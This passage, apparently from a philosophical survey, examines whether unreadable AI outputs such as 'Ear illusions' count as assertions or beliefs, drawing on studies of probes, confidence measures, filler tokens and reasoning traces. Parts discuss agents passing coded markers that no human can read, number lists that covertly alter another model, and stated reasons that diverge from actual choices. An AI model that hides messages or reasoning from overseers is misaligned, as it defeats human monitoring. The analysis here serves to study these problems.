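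Cappelen and Dever predict that these theories will prove too closely modeled on humans and that a more abstract notion of assertion will fit AI systems, though Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced such a notion or shown that it improves on existing ones. A notion broad enough to include the reply to the engineer would have to allow assertions that make no claim others can assess, and it is hard to see what use it would then have.

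### The sanction requirement

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for anything that can assert. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, roughly meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs merely have the function of being probable continuations. Developers often train such a model further so that its answers are correct or stay close to the evidence. Butlin and Viebahn accept that this training may give the outputs a descriptive function. They think that the resulting models still fail the second requirement, which Williams and Bayne break down into three conditions:

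- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since users can notice how often a chatbot is right. Some may meet the second, because developers use people's ratings of answers to adjust how a model responds. Butlin and Viebahn think none meet the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their verdicts, but it seems wrong to say that they are sanctioning it or that it asserts anything. A loss of credibility can be bad for a system only if the system has interests, and Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something. They see little reason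 to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

The requirement concerns what sort of thing the speaker is, so it allows for assertions by people who have no reputation to lose. An anonymous caller who reports a fire, for example, is someone whom others could sanction in different circumstances. The thermometer is a weaker point in the argument. There are other reasons to deny that it asserts anything, since it can't explain a reading, defend it or take it back. Williams and Bayne find the denial less obvious when they imagine a thermometer that can do these things.

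Unreadable outputs already fail the first condition, because the engineer can't keep track of whether "Ear illusions" was right. She can complain that the answer was useless and switch to another model, but that sanctions the model for failing to answer, not for making a false claim. She also can't ask for the evidence, correct a mistake or delete the table on the basis of the reply. This would be true even if the model were conscious and cared deeply about its reputation. Likewise, a man who answered her question in a private code he never explained would be unhelpful, but he wouldn't have misinformed her.

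An unreadable output could more easily have a descriptive function. The delivery cart's "vosk" might have the function of marking slippery floors even if no one could translate it. So an output can describe something without being an assertion to the people who see it.

### Borderline cases

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to insist that chatbots either assert or don't. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea of what her listener knows or of the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*, and compare her with a child who can take a few unsteady steps but can't quite walk.

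Williams and Bayne put chatbots in the same broad category. Chatbots switch between stating, asking, recommending and telling stories. They often explain and defend their statements, and retract them when shown to be wrong. The usual objections are that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, or the right relation to norms. Williams and Bayne argue that each of these comes in degrees, and that chatbots plausibly have some of them in part. Others, such as the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, deny that anything can be a speech act to some degree, since one either makes a promise or doesn't.

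The graded view is attractive when applied to speakers, but some outputs of a borderline asserter may not be even borderline assertions. A toddler's "zoo!" comes close to being an assertion because her father knows what he asked and where she went, and can fill in the rest, but her babbling doesn't come close. The phrase "code illusions" in METR's quotation from a model is rather like "zoo!", since the surrounding words narrow down its meaning, while "Ear illusions" is more like babble to present readers.

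Another compromise is that chatbots make *quasi-assertions*, which inform people the way assertions do but without any beliefs or intentions behind them. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argue that an airport loudspeaker announcement has the same function, and gives passengers knowledge in the same way, whether an employee or a computer makes it. They see no reason to say that the employee asserts that the flight is late but the computer does not.

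Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that the best cases of human assertion depend on *discursive respect*. A speaker with this attitude takes the hearer's goal in the conversation into account and acts accordingly. Almotahari argues that anyone who receives such respect in a joint activity owes it in return. But closing the browser tab while a chatbot is answering calls for no apology, unlike walking off while a friend is in the middle of a sentence. Almotahari concludes that people don't owe chatbots discursive respect, so chatbots have none for people and can't assert. Chatbots may pass on knowledge more as animal signals do.

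This argument shows less than it seems to. People may feel free to close the tab because they think a chatbot can't be hurt, even if it adapts its answers to what they want to know. Almotahari would say that adapting answers in this way isn't respect unless it creates an obligation to respond in kind. On that view, only a being with a certain moral standing can assert anything, and Almotahari does use "assertion" in a technical sense that excludes much of what young children say.

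Unreadable output fails by either standard. Quasi-assertion is supposed to inform people as assertion does, and the engineer learns nothing about the table from "Ear illusions". If a loudspeaker crackles too badly for anyone to make out a word, the passengers learn nothing about their flight, whoever or whatever is speaking. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory defends the view that chatbot conversation is a game of make-believe. That view doesn't help here either, because the engineer has no more reason to choose one pretense over another than she had to choose one ersatz meaning over another.

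### Messages for other models

These objections apply only to readers who can't interpret the output. A spy's coded telegram isn't an assertion to the clerk who forwards it, but it may well be one to headquarters. The same could be true of output that one AI system writes for another.

The two coding agents write "zib" beside files that are unsafe to edit. If the second agent edits marked files whenever it has evidence that the first has marked too many, and the first then becomes more careful, the second is tracking the first's credibility and the first is sensitive to this. They then meet two of the three conditions for sanctions, even if no human knows what "zib" means. They may fail the third because they lack interests, but a chatbot that writes perfect English may fail it for the same reason. Between these agents, "zib" is therefore about as likely to count as an assertion as "This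 file is unsafe to edit" would be. The compressed text that Zhu and colleagues studied is similar, since other models can recover the original message.

The number lists that change another model's behavior don't do so by assertion, even if they turn out to carry information. On the philosopher Mark Jary's account, the hearer of an assertion has safeguards against being misled. She can refuse to accept what she hears and consider what the speaker believes and intends. A model trained on number lists lacks these safeguards because training changes its weights directly, and it never considers a claim or decides whether to accept it.

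### Reasoning addressed to no one

The engineer at least asked a question and received a reply, but most strange text occurs in chains of thought, which much less clearly have an audience. The model might be its own audience, since it takes the text as input when it continues, much as a person can write a note to her future self. But much of what people write while they work something out isn't meant to inform anyone, even themselves. A mathematician who writes "$n$ is even" on scrap paper may be recording a result, trying out an assumption that she hopes to refute, or copying down the question.

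So a readable line of reasoning may not be an assertion, and a false line needn't be an error or a lie. Reasoning is closer to what Frege called judgment, the step from thinking something to accepting it as true, than to telling someone about it. But only some lines resemble judgments, since others are guesses and suppositions.

Readers of "Ear illusions" know neither the phrase's content nor its force. Even if they discovered that it meant a test was misleading, they would still have to find out whether GPT-5 had accepted this, was considering it or was dismissing it. The surrounding English might help, as "suppose" or "wait, no" often does. If a company presents a chain of thought to customers as an account of how the model reached its answer, the company is asserting something about the text, but that doesn't make the lines of the text assertions.

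### Moore's paradox as a test

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though this could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker, by asserting that it is raining, represents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. The absurdity comes from the act of asserting, so it should disappear when someone merely reads the words aloud.

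In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether language models take the speech act into account when they interpret a sentence. They tested 11 open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning mode on and off. They began with 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each: a Moorean one ("... but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("... but that's okay") and a contradiction ("... but it isn't"). The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she sincerely said each sentence.

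Like people, the models overall accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often. Rewording the Moorean sentences or inserting material between their two halves generally didn't make them more acceptable. In the reading test, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". The table shows how many percentage points the share of "yes" answers changed when Robin was in this classroom rather than simply making a statement.

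| What Robin says | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean sentence that isn't on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting made little difference except when Robin was reading aloud the claim she went on to disbelieve. For most of the models, then, the judgment depended on whether Robin was asserting the claim or reading it aloud.

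Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached their answers by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. A model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation and, separately, how likely she was to be in each situation given what she had said. If the model interprets Robin by working out what she would say, the two sets of ratings should match.

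Mostly they didn't. In one situation, Robin has checked that something is so, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. For example, she has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and still expects it to give way. Most of the models answered that Robin would not say the Moorean sentence here, and would say that the skywalk was unsafe. Yet when they were given the Moorean sentence, they answered that she might well be in this situation. With reasoning on, models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own answers about Robin had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, the range was 2% to 34%.

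The models' written reasoning suggests that they often applied a rule about the sentence instead. When the Moorean sentence came without any context, the models cited a rule in about 70% of their chains of thought, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. In the skywalk case, where Zheng and colleagues think the sentence is acceptable, Claude Haiku cited the rule every time and based its judgment on it about half the time. In their chains of thought, the models never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers, though they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its judgment.

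These results give some support to Williams and Bayne's suggestion that models partly grasp the norms of assertion. They don't show that models assert, because the experiment tested the models' judgments of Robin, not claims of their own, and judging assertions doesn't require being able to make them. The models' reliance on a recalled rule doesn't show that they can't assert, either. Children make assertions long before they can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and few adults work out from first principles what a speaker must believe. A more direct experiment would test whether a model avoids stating what it doesn't believe when it answers a question, but not when it reads aloud or writes fiction. Researchers would first need a way to tell what the model believes. They would also need to be able to read its statements, because they can't predict the effect of adding "but I don't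 believe that" to a claim they don't understand.

### Machines that speak for people

An output can convey an assertion even if the machine asserts nothing. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to the request an eight-year-old girl makes when her father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. When someone conveys a statement this way instead of a request, philosophers call it *proxy assertion*. For example, when a bank's system sends Lucie a letter stating that she is high risk, the bank asserts it, and she can complain to the bank.

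Williams and Bayne point out that this explains only some cases. A police department may endorse in advance whatever its automated system writes on traffic fines, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't speaking for anyone when someone chats with it. They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn: a proxy who reads from a script only transmits someone else's assertion, while a spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and so has to meet all the usual requirements for asserting. Chatbots seem to do more than read from a script, but treating them as spokespeople brings back the doubts about whether they can assert.

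An unreadable output can't count as an assertion, even by proxy. If a police system prints "Ear illusions" on a fine, the department hasn't accused the driver of anything in particular, despite its general endorsement of the system, so the driver has nothing to contest. The department is still responsible for using a faulty system, just as it would be if the system had jammed.

A firm can also interpret an opaque output and assert its own interpretation. If the credit-scoring system only shows a red light and the bank writes to Lucie that she is high risk, the bank has made that assertion. The light may track some category that humans have no word for. In that case, the bank's claim could be false even though the system worked perfectly, and the bank would be responsible for the error.

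### Proofs that nobody has read

AI-written proofs are nearly the opposite of unreadable text, because they prove an exact statement but possibly no one understands why it is true. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in four pages that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, working with Anthropic's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof as an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

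People can know what the archive proves without reading all of it, because a specialist can check that the final statement, with the definitions it uses, is the Riemann hypothesis. A critic could object that a definition is wrong or that the checking program has a bug, and Alpöge would know what he had to defend. Other mathematicians can rely on the result in their own work. His announcement is therefore an ordinary assertion, although the checking program, like a thermometer, asserts nothing. An engineer can similarly assert that a bridge will bear a certain load because a reliable simulation has shown it.

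People agree less about who should sign such work. A company might put its own name on a paper or list its model as the author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans.

An author's name normally gives credit and identifies who will answer for the work. Listing a model as an author may fairly record where a proof came from, but if Butlin and Viebahn are right, the model has nothing to lose when a paper is wrong, so readers still need a person or a company to hold to account. A company can lose credibility and customers, but its name doesn't tell a reader who will answer a technical question. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems can't be authors because they can't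 bear moral responsibility, and that the scientists who use them must supervise them, disclose what they did, and respond to questions from other scientists and the public. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, treats taking responsibility as one of the human contributions that deserve credit, along with choosing the problem and creating concepts.

Suppose a mathematics conference let authors use AI but required every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

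This would be more than assertion requires. On most of the proposed norms, a mathematician may assert a theorem because a trustworthy program has checked the proof, even if she can't follow it, just as she may assert a colleague's theorem. The video would test whether someone understands the work, which matters to organizers who want participants to learn from one another. But an author can explain accurately what a theorem states and why it matters without knowing why it is true, so how much the video tested would depend on what the organizers accepted as an explanation.

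## When a system can be credited with a belief

People can often tell what someone believes without understanding what they say. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and exclaims something in an unknown script. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. An observer can conclude that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous without translating the exclamation.

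GPT-5 might believe something that it never puts into readable words, with "Ear illusions" as the only outward sign. Whether that is possible depends on what having a belief requires.

### Behavior or an inner state

On the *behavioral standard*, a system believes something if we can reliably predict what it does by crediting it with that belief. Dennett's intentional stance is one version. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react in certain ways, whatever is going on in her brain.

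On the *representational standard*, a belief is a state inside the system that represents something as true and plays the right part in producing behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold some version of this view.

Schwitzgebel defends the behavioral standard by asking why we care about beliefs. Suppose two friends act, feel and reason the same way about dungarees, but one has a completely different internal structure. We could say that only the other friend "believes" dungarees are hideous, but we would then want a word for what the two share, and that word would be more useful. Critics object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying structure. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give us a science of humans or mammals, not of belief in general.

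Schwitzgebel also lists what a language model would have to do to behave as if it believed a claim: state it when asked, rely on it where it is relevant, rarely deny it, draw the obvious conclusions from it, and keep doing all this until it gets new evidence. In March 2025 he thought models managed this for common knowledge but not much else. When asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then counted along to cobalt.

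Nearly all these conditions concern text whose meaning we already know, so nobody could check them for a model that wrote only unreadable text. Robots are easier to judge. If someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot left in a drawer yesterday, and the robot goes back to that drawer, it is natural to say it thinks the pills are still there. A coding agent is more like the robot. We can credit it with beliefs under Dennett's test, despite the odd phrases in its reasoning, but only because we understand what it does to the code.

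The representational standard seems to offer more, since researchers can look inside a model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models and trained a small program to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity. On questions that mostly required recall, the program could predict the answer long before another model could do so by reading the chain of thought. On graduate-level science questions the gap was smaller, and it almost disappeared for one of the models. So a model can settle on an answer before the answer is evident in its text. But the researchers could identify this inner state only because the model eventually chose A, B, C or D.

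### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should know the truth.
- *Coherence*: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
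- *Uniformity*: the state works in the same way across subjects, so a method that reads it for sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers.
- *Use*: the model uses the state as one uses a belief when it works out what to write.

Each criterion comes in degrees, and none is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes did well until Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", which cut accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The state the probes had found was accurate on the original sentences but badly incoherent.

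Coherence alone is also too weak a requirement, because many other properties are coherent too. For example, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be consistent and accurate on settled facts. But perfect coherence is too strict a requirement, since people don't have it either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations but argues that approximate coherence is still informative.

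Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella when it rains. The researchers alter its internal activity so that its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves toward false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state as a belief.

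A state can have a large effect on behavior without being a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to a model's internal representation of an emotion. The representation meets the use criterion, because altering it changes what the model does. Its uniformity isn't yet established, and it is unclear what coherence would mean here, since one emotion doesn't logically imply another. Accuracy doesn't apply, because there is nothing for the emotion to be correct about.

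Suppose researchers find a state in GPT-5 that appears whenever the model writes "Ear illusions" and at no other time. The table shows what they could establish without a translation.

| Criterion | What they can check without a translation | What they can check only with one |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether altering the state changes what the model does | Whether the change is what one would expect from a change of belief |
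| Uniformity | Whether the same state appears in coding, math and other tasks | Whether it represents the same thing in each |
| Coherence | Whether the state reappears when the model repeats the task | Whether it fits the model's states for negations, rewordings and consequences |
| Accuracy | Nothing | Whether the state is correct |

The easiest thing to check about a state is its effect on behavior. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the model's behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. This experiment would work just as well if the reasoning were gibberish. But the umbrella test shows more than an effect, because we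 know what someone who doubted umbrellas would do. If altering the state behind "Ear illusions" changed GPT-5's behavior, the state could still be a belief, a goal or something like a mood.

Testing for coherence takes less knowledge than testing for accuracy. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Researchers can test this without knowing which claim is true, but they must know that the claims conflict. If the strings are unreadable, researchers don't know which ones, if any, contradict each other.

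Researchers could also test for belief indirectly, by finding the state that marks English sentences as true and checking whether it is active when GPT-5 writes "Ear illusions". If the state were highly uniform, they might learn that the model accepts the phrase as true without learning what it means, like someone who sees a tick beside a line in an unknown script. However, a probe gives some reading for any input, including noise, so the reading wouldn't show that the phrase means anything.

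### Crediting models with degrees of confidence

Beliefs can be more or less confident, and researchers often report how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about this practice:

- The *semantic* claim is that researchers generally mean these reports literally.
- The *metaphysical* claim is that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive.
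- The *epistemic* claim is that the measuring techniques may not track a model's confidence even if it has some.

The semantic claim matters because many researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, not just well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, things it rates at 80% turn out true 80% of the time, and these researchers recognize that a model could achieve this merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. The reports would be harmless if they were only shorthand for good calibration.

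For the metaphysical claim, Keeling and Street consider whether degrees of confidence best explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space using text commands. Statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but they could also do so if the model had *desires* that happened to match the truth.

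The epistemic claim has the most practical importance. Keeling and Street examine three techniques:

- *Asking the model how confident it is.* The answer is partly random, so the model may say 75% on one run and 90% on the next.
- *Asking the same question many times.* If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, its confidence is supposedly about 95%. But users can make the answers more uniform by changing a setting called temperature, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Keeling and Street think that suitable settings would remove this distortion, but that nobody has explained why the share of answers should then match the model's confidence.
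- *Reading the probabilities of the possible next tokens.* These are probabilities of words, and someone has to convert them into confidence in a claim.

One proposal for the conversion is to ask a yes-or-no question and compute

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{words for yes})}{P(\text{words for yes}) + P(\text{words for no})}$$

Suppose words for "yes" have a probability of 70%, words for "no" 10%, "probably" 12%, and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 8%. The formula gives 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. It leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also leaves out "probably", which does express one. It is hard to see how to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 70% chance of writing "yes". Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities.

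None of these techniques works on an unreadable string. The phrase "ear illusions" contains no stated level of confidence, and the formula would discard it along with "triangle". If GPT-5 wrote the phrase at the same point in 95 of 100 runs, its output would be very consistent, but nobody could say what claim it was confident in.

### A test of whether statements and actions fit together

Keeling and Street's worry is partly that each technique treats one kind of answer as if it were the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat every answer as an imperfect sign of a hidden degree of belief, and test whether the signs agree. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas:

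- *Medicine*: does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The profiles came from a US health survey.
- *Werewolf*: is this player secretly a werewolf? In this party game, players try to work out who among them has a hidden role, and the models read transcripts of games between leading language models.
- *Social science*: in this survey experiment, which of two conditions produced the higher average result?

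Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case: one for a probability, two for a rating or a range, and 13 for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might have to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, decide whether to accept a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, and decide whether to screen when missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who simply maximized the expected payoff would answer all three the same way.

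Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each model had a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For the prompt asking for a probability, they assumed that the answers would average $z$. For a decision $j$, they assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes to } j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of $\alpha_j$ to $\beta_j$ determines how sure the model must be before it tends to say yes, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply it switches. With $\alpha_j = 2.8$ and $\beta_j = 2$, for example, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when $z$ is about 0.2, and says yes about 94% of the time when $z$ is 0.5.

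After fitting these curves on some of the cases, they estimated $z$ for new cases from a model's three probability judgments alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions alone and used it to predict the judgments. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

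For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves brought no detectable improvement. Predictions for the best models also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on two areas and tested them on the third, or left out a type of decision and tested them on that.

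The models also differed in how well they followed instructions. Weaker ones often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't presented as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, came closest to the thresholds it was given. Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable language models are worth describing as having beliefs, though early ones weren't necessarily. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein found good evidence that language models have internal representations, but left open whether they have stable dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence that capable models do, at least for single decisions.

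### What this supports for readable statements

The study is a good reason to take a capable model's stated probabilities seriously. For the best models, the answer to "what is the probability?" alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. If such a model's output is that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease, an observer can predict fairly well whether it will recommend screening or take a bet. The statement is connected to the model's other behavior much as a person's statement of belief is connected to theirs.

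The connection between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions isn't perfect. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's decisions carried some information about the patient's true condition that its stated probability left out. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

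Statements about *reasons* are less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products that differed in four features, such as safety and durability. A simple statistical model of each language model's past choices predicted 80% of its new ones. But the feature that the language model named as most important matched the statistical model's top feature only 61% of the time. Some mismatches were near-ties between two features, but in a set of 314 mismatches, removing information about the statistical model's top feature changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the feature the language model had named.

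### Why it doesn't extend to unreadable output

Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if their software could extract an answer from all 16 responses. This rule excluded very few cases for most models, but it excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. A response could fail because of its format alone, so the failed responses weren't necessarily gibberish. The high scores therefore don't cover any response without a recognizable answer.

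More data wouldn't solve this problem. The hidden number is a degree of belief about a question that the researchers chose and wrote in English, and the model's stated probability determines what each value means. With "Ear illusions", there is no such question, and no statement to show what the values mean.

The method could still reveal a belief in a model whose reasoning was unreadable, if its answers were clear. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked for a probability several times. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case depended on which reasoning text it had written. Researchers could ask the same questions after a garbled passage and perhaps find that the model had become surer that a patient was ill. But they would learn this from its answers, and the passage itself might not contain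 any claim about the patient.

### The skeptic's reply

A skeptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital risk calculator, for example, might compute one number for each patient and feed it into 16 templates. One template might print the number, and another might recommend screening if it is above a threshold. That single hidden number would predict the calculator's outputs almost perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

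The calculator example shows that passing this test isn't enough for belief, but it doesn't show that capable models lack beliefs, because they can do far more than the calculator. They respond sensibly to newly worded instructions, and the same simple pattern holds across topics as different as kidney disease and party games. On Schwitzgebel's account, having a belief means having a wide range of dispositions, and the calculator has only the few its programmers gave it.

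It is also difficult to credit models with beliefs because their apparent beliefs are easy to change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a new prompt has changed what a model believes or only the role it is playing.

Experiments on a model's internal states could change minds on both sides. A skeptic who holds the representational standard should become more willing to credit the model with belief if researchers found an internal state that tracked the hidden number across all 16 prompts, and if raising that state's value made the model report a higher probability and made it readier to screen, bet and vote accordingly. A defender should become more doubtful if raising the reported probability left the decisions unchanged, since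 the model's words and actions would then have separate sources. The defender's case would also weaken if the predictions failed in long tasks, which Smolin and Wilder haven't tested. None of these results would persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks a system without conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer, however well it behaved.

Researchers could look at what GPT-5 does after writing "Ear illusions". Suppose it reran its tests, but stopped once it had evidence that they were sound. The belief that the tests were misleading would predict this behavior, so there would be a good case for crediting GPT-5 with that belief. But the evidence would be the repeated tests. The phrase might express the belief or be only a symptom of it, like the scream of someone who believes that the house is on fire.

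## Whether unreadable reasoning text contributes to the answer

GPT-5's phrase "Ear illusions" might be only a symptom of something in the model, or it might help the model reach its answer. Researchers with access to the model could test this by deleting the phrase and letting the model continue. If the answers were just as good, that would be strong evidence that the phrase is noise. Worse answers would weaken that case, but the phrase still might not mean anything.

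A token can improve a model's answer without being about the question, because it gives the model more room to compute. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, where it can also read the internal states it computed for earlier tokens. Each extra token therefore gives the model another place to work something out and store the result. Similarly, saying "um" before answering a hard question may help a person answer better by giving them time to think.

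*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts two explanations of why chains of thought improve answers. The first is that the model uses the facts and intermediate results in the text. The second is that the text mainly lets the model do more computation before it answers.

### Dots in place of reasoning

The clearest cases of meaningless text helping a model answer involve *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to say whether a list contains any three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal ten. With lists of 12 three-digit numbers, models that wrote dots first were right every time, while models that had to answer at once were right 66% of the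 time, which was close to guessing.

The dots help because the model can add up a different pair of numbers at each dot, then check whether a third number cancels any of the sums. But models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Models learned to use the dots only when their training data also included written solutions that split the puzzle into parts they could work on simultaneously. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots.

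Some larger models answer better with filler text, such as dots, even without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of simple equation problems when it had to answer at once, and 61% with filler before the answer. Counting or reciting the alphabet can help about as much as dots. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also improved from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots itself. GPT-5's reasoning sometimes contains blocks of dots, which might help in the same way.

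Brauer and colleagues also copied DeepSeek V3's internal states at the dots in one equation problem to the dots in another. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the other problem's answer. The dots were identical in the two problems, so the information must have been in the internal states rather than the text. A dot can therefore be useful without representing anything, even if the internal state at that dot represents a number.

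Dots can't replace every kind of reasoning. Since they are all the same, a model can't use them to record the result of one step for use in the next. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies the task of checking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. For an idealized transformer, a written chain of thought needs to grow only in proportion to the string's length, while the number of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of that length. If a real model could solve long problems of this kind only by writing unreadable text, its choice of tokens would very probably carry information.

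Filler can also lower accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B got about 91% of four-digit multiplications right without filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but lists of animals, fruits or colors lowered it almost to zero. So a text can affect an answer without containing anything relevant to it.

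### Search records from the wrong maze

Unlike dots, which are blank, most reasoning text looks like a derivation of the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether it has to be one to contribute to the answer. Reasoning in English is hard to check mechanically, so they trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, explored it, and a correct path.

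A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of further steps to the goal if there were no walls. For example, if the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), the neighboring cell (1, 4) has $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, so $f = 3$. The record, or *trace*, lists each cell that the algorithm adds to its list and each one that it finishes with, along with these numbers.

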